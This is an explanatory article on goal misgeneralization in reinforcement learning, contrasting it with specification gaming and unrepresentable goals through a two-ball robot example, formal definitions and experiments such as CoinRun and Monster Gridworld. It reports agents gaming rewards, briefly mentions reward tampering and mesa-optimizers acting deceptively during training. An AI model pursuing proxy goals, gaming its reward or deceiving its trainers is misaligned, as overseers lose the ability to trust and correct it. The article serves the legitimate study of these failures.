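# Distinguishing goal misgeneralization from specification gaming and unrepresentable goals

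## What are the three ways a trained system can end up with the wrong goal?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the reward used in training was correct. AI alignment researchers usually explain it by contrast with specification gaming, in which a system scores highly by exploiting a flaw in the reward. A third possibility is that the system cannot represent the intended goal, because its inputs, architecture or concepts leave out something the goal depends on. These failures can produce very similar behavior, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

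### Training, reward and distribution shift

Most of the standard examples come from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by scoring what it does. The system, called the agent, observes its situation and takes an action. The situation then changes, and a reward function returns a number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example in which an agent moves one cell at a time on a grid no larger than ten by ten, gains 50 points for entering a goal cell and loses one point at every step. If nothing else interferes, the best policy is to take the shortest path to the goal.

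*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that once training is over, an agent's actions depend on its network's parameters and inputs, and no longer on the objective that selected it. If those parameters encode something other than what the reward was meant to teach, nothing in the running system will correct them.

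Training also covers only part of what the agent will later meet. The training distribution is the set of situations that come up in training and how often each one occurs. A distribution shift is a change between those situations and later ones, such as different mazes, different users or a pandemic. After a shift, the agent may still behave as intended. It may stop functioning competently and freeze or move about aimlessly, which is a capability failure. Or it may keep all its skill but use it for the wrong purpose. Only this last outcome raises the question of what goal the system has, and "goal" here mostly describes behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a system's behavior as consistent with a goal if the system can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. They do not require the system to represent the goal internally or to desire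 to pursue it.

### A robot and two balls

A hypothetical example helps compare the explanations. A robot faces a table with a red ball and a blue ball, and its designers want it to pick up the red one.

In version A, the designers reward the robot for every touch of a ball. This is understandable, since the robot cannot pick up a ball without touching it. But repeated touches earn the same reward as the first, so the robot learns to tap a ball over and over until time runs out. The reward is misspecified, and the tapping is specification gaming. It involves no distribution shift, and anyone watching the training runs would see the problem.

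In version B, the designers reward the robot only for lifting the red ball, which is exactly what they want, and the robot's camera records color. But by accident, the red ball was always on the left during training, so the robot learns to pick up the left ball and receives full reward. When someone later puts the red ball on the right, the robot lifts the blue one as skillfully as before. "Pick up the left ball" is a proxy goal, meaning that it earned as much reward in training as the intended goal but can lead to different behavior elsewhere. A situation where the two goals do lead to different behavior, such as the table with the red ball on the right, is a distinguishing situation, and none occurred in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes the dangerous kind of shift as one where distinguishing situations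 are rare in training and common in deployment.

Version C is the same as version B except that the camera is greyscale, and the two balls look identical in grey. The reward is still correct, and the red ball is still always on the left in training. The robot again learns to pick up the left ball, earns full reward, and lifts the blue ball once someone swaps the positions.

The trained robots in versions B and C behave the same way on both the old table and the new one, so an observer could not tell them apart, but the explanations for their behavior differ. Training in version B happened not to produce a robot that goes by color, although it could have. That outcome was impossible in version C because the network never receives color information.

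### The three cases in symbols

The notation Shah and colleagues use to describe misgeneralization can be extended to cover all three cases. They start from a family of functions F, called the hypothesis class, such as all the functions a given neural network could compute with some setting of its parameters. Each function, or policy, f has a score s(f) on the training data, which in reinforcement learning is the training reward it collects. The policy the designers intend is f*. Training searches F for a policy with a high s.

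Case 1: s rewards the wrong thing. F contains some policy f that the designers do not want, and s(f) > s(f*).

In the second case, goal misgeneralization, the specification is correct and the system can represent the intended goal. But it can also represent another goal that scores about the same under the specification and leads to different behavior in situations that training left out.

Case 3: f* is not in F (in symbols, f* ∉ F). Training can return, at best, the highest-scoring policy that F does contain.

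Version A is an instance of case 1, with tapping as the policy that outscores f*. Version B is an instance of case 2, with "left" as the rival. In Version B, the score does not distinguish between the two policies. According to Shah and colleagues, which one the model learns then depends on its inductive biases, meaning its built-in leanings toward some solutions over others, and on chance, such as the random starting values of its parameters. Brown and Young (2026) found some evidence of such a bias in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a fixed shape and color in a maze, then offered them pairs of other objects. The agents tended to follow shape more than color, although their reward had never favored either.

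Version C falls under case 3 because no policy in F can equal the intended policy f*. Let x be the table with the red ball on the left and y the table with the red ball on the right, so that f*(x) = left and f*(y) = right. The greyscale camera produces the same picture of both tables, so f(x) = f(y) for every policy f in F. But the robot never saw y in training, and on x the policy "left" does what f* would have done. Nobody can tell from its perfect score that F lacks f*.

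More than one of these conditions can hold at once. For example, a team could reward touches and mount a greyscale camera, which would give its robot two problems. The three cases work better as questions to ask about a failure than as mutually exclusive categories.

### Two kinds of misspecification, and underspecification

The word "misspecification" has largely unrelated meanings in cases 1 and 3. In alignment research, it normally refers to the reward. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) defines specification as the task of conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want it to do. Reward misspecification is a failure at that task. An endnote adds that "specification" can also refer to other parts of the design process, such as model specification, but excludes that sense from the discussion.

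The sense in the endnote is the one a statistician would think of first. Model misspecification means that the truth lies outside the set of hypotheses the learner can express. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) defines it as p* ∉ H, where p* is the truth and H is the hypothesis space. This is case 3 in different notation. The paper illustrates it with a curve-fitting problem in which the real noise is heavy-tailed, so large errors are fairly common, but the analyst has assumed that the noise follows a bell curve. Even infinite data would not bring the fitted distribution to the true one. This usage remains standard. For instance, *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) studies a learner whose hypothesis class sits inside a broader class, where the true process may lie in the part the learner lacks. Statisticians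 call the opposite assumption, that the truth does lie in the learner's class, realizability.

Carrying this over to goals raises a problem. Kato and colleagues hold that model misspecification always exists, because every model simplifies. If so, f* ∉ F is true of practically every trained system and is no use as a diagnosis. The important questions are how far the nearest member of F is from the truth, and in which situations. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) defines a measure for problems where the learner estimates a probability. The misspecification is at most κ if the class contains a function that is within κ of the true probability on every input.

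For the greyscale robot, let the quantity to be estimated be the probability that the red ball is on the left, which is 1 for table x and 0 for table y. Any function of the greyscale picture must assign both tables the same number p, so its error is 1 − p on x and p on y. The larger of these errors is smallest at p = ½, so κ is ½, no better than tossing a coin. A slightly blurry color camera would give a κ close to zero, which is too small to call the intended goal unrepresentable. But over the training tables alone, where the red ball was always on the left, κ is exactly zero even for the greyscale camera, so a gap in the hypothesis class as large as this one can be undetectable from the training data.

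In case 2, the reward is right and the class is large enough, but several solutions fit the training data and the reward about equally well and behave differently on other data. This is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that it was common in systems based on deep learning and a key reason why they perform worse than expected in use. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain, meaning examples similar to the training data that the developers kept back for testing. Developers often treat such predictors as interchangeable because they do equally well on that test.

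Version B fits the definition. Held-out data from its training domain would consist of more tables with the red ball on the left, so a robot that goes by color would do exactly as well on them as one that goes by position. The two robots would differ only on tables from outside that domain. Underspecification is a wider notion than goal misgeneralization because it also covers image classifiers and other predictors that have no goal in the relevant sense. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) connect the two in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they say that the link from situations to reward was underspecified in their training environments. One of these was CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level.

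Underspecification and model misspecification trade off against each other. A larger hypothesis class is more likely to contain the truth, but, as Kato and colleagues observe, its best member is also harder to find. Enlarging the class may achieve little on its own, as the example of the two balls shows. If the engineers replace the greyscale camera with a color one, F now contains f*, but it also still contains "left", which still scores perfectly. This turns version C into version B, and after retraining on the same tables the robot may still lift the blue ball.

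### Where the alignment terms came from

Most alignment vocabulary divides these failures into two groups, so version C has no category of its own. Leike and colleagues made an early division of this kind in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They gave each of their small environments a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R*, which the agent never sees and which measures what the designers want. An environment poses a "specification problem" if R and R* differ and a "robustness problem" if they are identical. In one specification problem, a box stands between the agent and its goal cell. R rewards the agent for reaching the goal, whatever happens to the box, while R* deducts 5 or 10 points if the agent pushes the box against a wall or into a corner, from which the agent cannot move it back.

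By this test, version A poses a specification problem, and versions B and C pose robustness problems. "Robustness" is a very broad category, since it would also cover a robot that dropped every ball after a change of lighting. The division has lasted anyway. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models in the same gridworlds and reports observed and hidden reward separately.

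A finer scheme, which Shah and colleagues take from Ortega and colleagues (2018), distinguishes three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers want (their "wishes"), the design objective is the one they use to build the system (the "blueprint"), and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally, the robot moves the mug within a certain time and breaks nothing. The design objective might be a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalizes slowness and misplacement. The robot's behavior in use then shows its revealed objective. For Shah and colleagues, a gap between the ideal and design objectives leads to specification gaming, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives leads to goal misgeneralization. Version C again counts as goal misgeneralization,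 like version B, because its blueprint is correct but its behavior departs from it.

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms "outer" and "inner" alignment in 2019 and used them more narrowly than people do now. They were writing about mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search over possible outputs or plans and pick those that do well by some objective of their own. Outer alignment meant matching the training objective to the programmers' intentions, and inner alignment meant matching the network's own objective to the training objective. Their toy example closely resembles version B. An agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, and in training all the doors are red. If it is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for the doors or for whatever is red.

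By then, the resulting behavior had several names. Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit Paul Christiano with distinguishing, in 2018, between "benign" failures, where an agent loses its competence in a new situation, and "malign" ones, where it competently pursues something unintended. Langosco and colleagues list "reward-result gap", also from 2018, and "objective robustness failure", which they had used in an earlier version of their own paper. Rohin Shah, the lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, proposed "goal misgeneralization", the term that remained in use. Langosco and colleagues adopted it partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. The term dropped the requirement of an inner search, and both teams insist in their 2022 papers that goal misgeneralization can happen without one. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a short piece for general readers by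 Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), emphasizes the contrast with specification gaming, which comes from a poor choice of reward.

The older terms, outer and inner misalignment, survived alongside the new ones, and people began to treat the two pairs as equivalent. *Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) offers a rule for telling the two failures apart when a trained policy acts competently but undesirably in a new environment. If the original reward function gives the behavior high reward, the failure is one of outer alignment, or reward misspecification. If it gives low reward, the failure is one of inner alignment, or goal misgeneralization. Tapping in version A scores high, so it is reward misspecification. Lifting the blue ball scores nothing whichever camera the robot has, so the rule classes both versions B and C as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would not apply that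 term to the greyscale robot, because their definition requires that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, and this robot is not.

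## How is goal misgeneralization defined, and what does each definition exclude?

Goal misgeneralization has two standard definitions, both from 2022, and only one contains the clause that excludes the greyscale robot. Each definition has to specify what counts as competence and what counts as a purpose when an observer sees only behavior. Langosco and colleagues compare two statistical explanations of the behavior, while Shah and colleagues ask what the system could do after a little more training.

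### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues consider an agent trained on a reward R, which they assume is correct and call the intended objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent gets low reward under R in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′, which they call its behavioral objective.

"Appears to optimize" needs a test, because any behavior is optimal for some goal. A robot that never moves, for example, is optimal for the goal of staying still. The definition's test comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system mechanically and explaining it by its beliefs and goals. A device is a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is a system described by what it optimizes. A falling stone is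 poorly described as an agent, because a goal of reaching the ground would not explain why it falls along a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

To make the comparison exact, let τ be a trajectory, meaning a record of what the system observed and did. Langosco and colleagues define two probabilities for it:

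p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals, each written as a reward function R. p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ, and η_agt(R) is a prior weight, meaning how plausible that goal seemed before the behavior was observed. The second sum does the same for mechanical rules d. Each "mixture" is therefore a weighted average of the probability of τ over all explanations of one kind.

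Some mechanical rule will usually fit a trajectory well, but there are so many rules that each gets only a tiny weight. In the small grid where Orseau and colleagues tried the method, a deterministic rule assigned one of four moves to each of 24 contexts, so there were about 10^14 possible rules, but they considered only four goals. Each goal also determines what to do from every square, so a single goal can explain a lot of behavior.

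A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization, by the formal definition, if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces in the test environment. An observer can then work out which goal the agent seems to have:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

After an observation, each goal's weight is proportional to its earlier weight times the probability of the observed behavior under that goal. Take the robot with the color camera from version B, and suppose that an agent with either goal, "lift the red ball" or "lift the left ball", lifts the correct ball for its goal nine times out of ten. If the two goals start with equal weight, watching the robot on the training tables leaves the weights unchanged, because the same lift is correct for both goals. Once the red ball is on the right, a single lift of the blue ball raises the weight of "left" to 0.9,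 and a second raises it to about 0.99.

p_agt(τ | R) can be defined in different ways. A popular model makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(R(τ)), so one extra point of reward makes a trajectory e times as likely. Another option would be to train a real system on R many times and observe its behavior. This would account for the biases of the actual training algorithm, but it is computationally intractable.

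### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They used scripts, rather than trained agents, to generate four kinds of trajectory, and computed both mixtures for each kind. The agent mixture gave equal weight to every accessible square as a possible goal, plus the true goal, and the device mixture gave equal weight to every rule. Both allowed for mistakes by averaging over all possible error rates.

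| Behavior | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the two middle columns mean a better explanation. The last column is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev), which follows from Bayes' rule if agents and devices start out equally likely. The two scores for goal misgeneralization, in the second row, differ by 15.9, so with natural logarithms the behavior is about eight million times as likely under the agent mixture as under the device mixture.

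The behavior in the third row imitates that of a policy that has memorized one route. From a random start, the policy wanders for up to 50 steps and follows the old route only if it crosses it. The probability of 0.0674 means that the device mixture explains this behavior about fourteen times as well as the agent mixture, though neither explains it well. Orseau and colleagues obtained a similar figure, 0.08, for 100 purely random steps.

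Fourteen to one is a fairly thin margin, since an observer who began by thinking agents fourteen times as likely as devices would end up undecided. The misgeneralizing policy scores 0.9999, the same as the policy that always finds the goal, so comparing the mixtures only separates purposeful behavior from aimless behavior. The "low reward" clause has to distinguish these two policies.

The test was also easy, because the scripted agents took shortest paths to single squares and the agent mixture consisted of goals of exactly that form. The result confirms that the formula behaves as intended on simple cases like these, but does not show how it would perform on a trained network. For the game-playing agents in the same paper, Langosco and colleagues proposed a plausible proxy goal and checked it against the agents' behavior, without computing the mixtures.

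### Capabilities and consistent goals

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that applied to any learning system, including those that don't use reinforcement learning, and they built it from two notions. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning can mean writing a better prompt or training further on a small amount of data. A model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it already performs that task well without tuning. Several goals can be consistent with the same behavior, and the set can change from one setting to another.

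Goal misgeneralization requires that, in the test setting, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. For their examples, Shah and colleagues add that the other goal should be a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible, which rules out trivial goals such as "staying put".

They illustrate the definition with an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight on three features (its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night), multiplies each by a learned weight, and books the flight with the highest total. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. In training, she picks a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her weights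 give these flights −10, −12 and −13. The weights 1, −5 and 2, which raise the scores of expensive flights and night flights, give 9, 1 and 3, so they lead to the same choice. Suppose the assistant learns these second weights and later has to choose between a non-stop day flight costing 3 and a non-stop night flight costing 9. Alice's weights give −3 and −12, but the assistant's give 3 and 11, so it books the night flight although Alice would much prefer the day flight.

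Shah and colleagues say that whether a system is capable of a task is a "thorny question" in general, but for the toy case they count resetting the three weights as quick tuning. Setting them to −1, −5 and −3 gives perfect bookings, so the assistant is capable of booking what Alice wants, and its failure is goal misgeneralization. The assistant is not capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because no setting of the weights can express that goal. If Alice had wanted that flight, a bad booking would have been a capability failure, however consistently the assistant pursued something else.

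The main difference is that Shah and colleagues require that the agent could have pursued the right goal, while Langosco and colleagues do not. If an agent skillfully pursues the wrong goal and would need long retraining to pursue the right one, only Langosco and colleagues would count it as goal misgeneralization. Their agents-and-devices definition excludes a mislabeled photograph or a language model's bad answer when no reinforcement learning is involved, but Shah and colleagues can include both.

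Both definitions exclude incoherent behavior. For example, Shah and colleagues describe an agent that was trained to visit colored spheres but got stuck near the top of the map when they flipped its view upside down. Both definitions also exclude an agent that behaves badly but scores well on the intended reward.

Some definitions are looser. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines goal misgeneralization as an AI learning a goal that appears correct in training but turns out to be wrong in deployment. This definition requires neither capability nor low reward. The paper also treats reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the mechanism that delivers its reward, as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, reward tampering would count only if "test reward" means the reward the designers' formula should have produced, not the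 inflated reward the agent receives.

### Inner goals and search

Langosco and colleagues treat the reward function that best explains a system's trajectories as its goal. Like Shah and colleagues, they do not require the goal to exist inside the system.

This is also why neither definition requires an inner search process. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that can choose strong moves without searching through possible continuations. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go is very simple to express. It is therefore natural to describe the network as an agent, even though it only reacts to the current board.

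The two teams still disagree about how mesa-optimization relates to goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues treat it as the type of goal misgeneralization in which the network searches for ways to achieve an explicitly represented objective. Langosco and colleagues think the two overlap, but that neither contains the other. A mesa-optimizer could fall outside goal misgeneralization by pursuing the correct objective through unwelcome means, like a forecasting system that makes its own prophecies come true, or by behaving deceptively in training, without any distribution shift. They concede that under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, the misaligned kind might be equivalent to goal misgeneralization. Under the usual narrow definition, evidence about whether a network performs search would neither establish nor rule out goal misgeneralization.

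The blog post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* objects that the term suggests a system had the right concept and extended it badly, when the system may never have had the concept and may instead have had a mixture of other drives that happened to balance in training. One reply in the comments was that "mis" expresses the programmer's point of view, as when someone says that their software did the wrong thing. Another was that what misgeneralizes is the behavioral goal, which observers ascribe to the system to predict it, and not something innate.

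The second reply fits both definitions, but it makes no claim about mechanism. Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, accepted this in an interview quoted in Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). Krakovna said that the system might be "just following the wrong heuristic", and that talk of a learned goal was perhaps more of a shorthand. According to Hadshar, the examples so far conclusively show only behavioral misgeneralization. But Hadshar also says this may not matter much, because a sufficiently capable system that behaves this way is misaligned in practice, whatever its internal representations.

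### The choice of prior

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They add that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into the division between agents and devices.

The set of goals considered can determine whether a system counts as an agent or a device. In one experiment, Orseau and colleagues drew a path on which the system heads for a magenta balloon but turns towards a green one before reaching it. When the agent mixture contains only agents that keep one goal throughout, the device mixture explains the path much better, scoring 64.5 against the agent's 92.1 (lower is better). When the mixture also includes agents that occasionally switch goals, the agent's score for the same path improves to 30.3 and the system counts as an agent. Langosco and colleagues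 left switching out of their own test, where it made no difference because each scripted agent had a single destination. Without switching, the test could easily classify a trained agent that moves from one aim to another as a device.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do without prior weights. They measure how much better a candidate goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. For each level of success at the goal, they construct the most random policy that achieves it, then keep whichever of these policies predicts the system best. If a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the measure is 0.19. If it always heads for the cheese, the measure is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. When the goal is unknown, they search a class of goals and take the best fit.

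This moves the difficulty from the weights to the choice of goal class. If the goals in the class can refer to the system's own actions, and the class is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some goal in the class is to act exactly as that policy does. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore not be very informative. The score also depends on the situations in which it is measured, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. This makes the score awkward to use for studying failures that appear only after a distribution shift. MacDermott and colleagues leave to future work the problem of separating true goals from ones that merely fit a particular distribution.

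Another of their experiments shows a problem with inferring a behavioral objective. They rewarded an agent for reaching any square in a goal region and enlarged the region. The optimal policy heads for the region's nearest squares, so a narrower goal that values only those squares fits the behavior better than the real reward does, even though the agent is doing what its designers reward. An inferred R′ that differs from R is therefore not enough to show that anything has gone wrong, and that judgment depends heavily on whether the reward is low.

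### How low is low reward?

Neither definition sets a threshold for low reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward, and that Shah and colleagues specify no reference value, although they show a random policy's score in two examples.

Marklund and colleagues want to distinguish catastrophic outcomes from merely imperfect ones, and they propose two reference values. The baseline value V∅ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designers' preferences, such as a series of states drawn at random. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

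V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V∅

In the paper's grid example, V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so a return of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree one half. A robot that knocks over a vase gets a return slightly below the baseline, so its behavior is harmful but not catastrophic.

They did not design these values to fix the definition of goal misgeneralization, and the baseline would be a poor cut-off for it. In the CoinRun game, reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. The baseline of deploying no agent is therefore 0, the lowest possible score, so even an agent that ignored the coin would never fall below it. Langosco and colleagues used a more suitable comparison for that game: an agent that cannot see the coin but still bumps into it occasionally. But this works only because they already knew which object mattered.

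Another option, used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, is to measure regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy. Every imperfect policy has some regret, so one still has to decide how much is too much. They do define success in training exactly, counting a policy as good enough if its average training reward is within ε of the best achievable. If α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing situations, they prove that goal misgeneralization is possible when α ≤ ε. If each level is worth at most one point, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most α on average, because it loses reward only on the distinguishing levels. With a tolerance of 0.02, a robot that saw the red ball on the right in one training table out of a hundred could still go by position and pass. The theorem does not predict which policy training will find.

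The phrase "low reward" in the 2022 definition has a deeper problem, which one of its co-authors raised in a comment on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. The comment called the definition flawed in many ways. The reward is a function of states in the training environment, whereas an agent's inner goal might concern a world that extends well beyond it, so the two are different types of thing. The definition also requires a reward for situations that training left out, but the commenter called it "sketchy" to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution at all. The commenter still stood by the definition because every alternative they knew of had flaws of similar size.

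### A wrong goal or a lost skill

Even with an agreed threshold, it can be hard to tell a wrong goal from a lost capability outside toy environments. Hadshar gives the example of a system trained to recognize malignant tumors in photographs, which learns to rely on rulers because they appeared more often next to malignant tumors. On more varied photographs, it still detects rulers well but detects tumors badly, which could be described as either a wrong goal or a failed capability. Shah and colleagues list this classifier among their examples of goal misgeneralization, with the detection of image features as the capability that survives.

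Their capability clause suggests a way to decide. One could briefly retrain the classifier on photographs where rulers and malignancy are unrelated, and see whether it learns to recognize tumors much faster than an untrained network would. If it does, it was already capable of the intended task. But learning speed is a matter of degree, and the definition does not specify how much faster is enough. Shah and colleagues call the definition provisional and hope for a better one.

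The two failures can also share a cause inside a system. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that plan by proposing targets and estimating whether they can reach them. It calls the split between goal and capability a sensible abstraction for describing behavior. But estimating whether a target is reachable is itself a capability that may fail to generalize, and an agent that estimates wrongly will also favor the wrong targets. Correcting these estimates reduces both kinds of failure.

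Hadshar finds the overlap partly reassuring, because if a badly wrong goal usually comes with a visible loss of performance, developers are unlikely to deploy the system. But they would have to test it in situations where the loss would show, and the tumor classifier would have passed any test that used photographs like those in its training set.

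## What do experiments with a correct reward show?

To demonstrate goal misgeneralization, an experiment has to rule out the simpler explanation that the reward was wrong. Games are convenient for this because researchers write the reward themselves and can keep the same formula when they change the situation. If the formula rewards only the intended outcome, and the agent's new behavior scores badly under it, specification gaming is a poor explanation. It also helps to train a similar agent on better data. If that agent learns the intended goal, the failure was not caused by a goal the system cannot represent.

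Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in 2022. They suggested two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations, rather than just memorize sequences of moves, and there must be a proxy goal for it to learn. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee failure. Most of the experiments used Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games that generates new levels automatically. The agents learned from screen images, usually on 100,000 levels.

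### Coins, cheese and colored lines

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin brings a reward, and touching it ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains that this reward is correct because the agent receives it if and only if it collects the coin.

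Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, moving right had earned exactly as much reward as getting the coin, and the agents' behavior in further tests fit the goal "move right" better than "move to the wall". Shah and colleagues note that the game's default version puts the coin at the right-hand end, so the researchers had to change only the test levels.

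The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that cannot see it and only bumps into it by accident, so the coin may have had a little influence on their behavior. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

The researchers then randomized the coin's position in some of the training levels. Randomizing 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to skip the coin, and randomizing more levels reduced skipping further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agents then found it wherever it was placed. Neither team changed the reward, so these results are good evidence that the reward did not cause the failure. They also show that the same type of network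 could learn to seek the coin from the same type of image, which rules out an unrepresentable goal.

In the first of two maze experiments, the reward was again correct. A mouse received it only for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

The other maze was designed to rule out position as an explanation. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). The training reward was correct in that the agent received it only for reaching the yellow line. But neither test object is a yellow line, so choosing the gem is a failure only if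 the designers wanted lines, a condition Langosco and colleagues state themselves.

### Keys, shields and a misleading partner

In Keys and Chests, the agent moves around a maze, picks up keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening a chest brings a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This behavior looks as much like a perceptual mistake as a wrong goal, but the hoarding is easier to read as a goal. Keys were a more frequent target than chests and usually led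 to reward, so "collect keys" may have been easier to learn.

Shah and colleagues built an example, Monster Gridworld, in which the rules and starting position stay the same and only the episode length changes. The 14-by-14 grid contains five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains one point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield, and the agent loses no points. Collecting a shield earns no points. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

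One group of agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They still collected some apples, but they picked up fewer apples and more shields than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the 200-step group, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. Longer training episodes were enough to teach the intended goal under the same reward.

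An agent can also cause the shift while it is still learning. In another of the team's environments, the agent earned a point for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so chopping slowly earned the most reward in the long run. But while the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more. Although the reward was correct throughout, the agent cut down nearly everything when it became skilled, and then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop more slowly.

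The agent in Shah and colleagues' best-known example came from another research project. It has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gains reward for going to the correct next sphere and loses reward for going to a wrong one. In training, an expert bot often accompanied the agent, visiting the spheres in the right order and sometimes disappearing partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared.

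In the test, an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order replaced the expert. The agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy, even though the agent's inputs included its past reward, which showed at every step that it was losing points. The reward counts as correct because it depended only on the agent's own visits, not on staying close to the expert. However, the agent was separately trained to predict the expert's position, which may have made following easier to learn.

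Shah and colleagues say that the sphere agent could, in principle, easily notice its mistake. This is weaker evidence than the results from CoinRun and Monster Gridworld, where different training data produced agents that did the right thing. For the sphere agent, they report only its developers' suggestion that training with a wider range of partners would help.

### Color, shape and chance

The 89% result for the yellow gem is the weakest of the 2022 findings. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) pointed out that the agent sees each level at 64 by 64 pixels, while a human viewer sees it at 512 by 512. In a sample of 100 levels, the lower resolution completely erased the line in about half and the gem in only about 20%. So the agent often went for the gem when it could not see the red line, which put it in much the same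 position as the greyscale robot.

They built a simpler version with pure colors and a five-by-five maze without dead ends, where both objects were always visible. A training run took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. They also measured skill separately from preference. A trained agent reached an object in about four steps, and a random agent in about 96.

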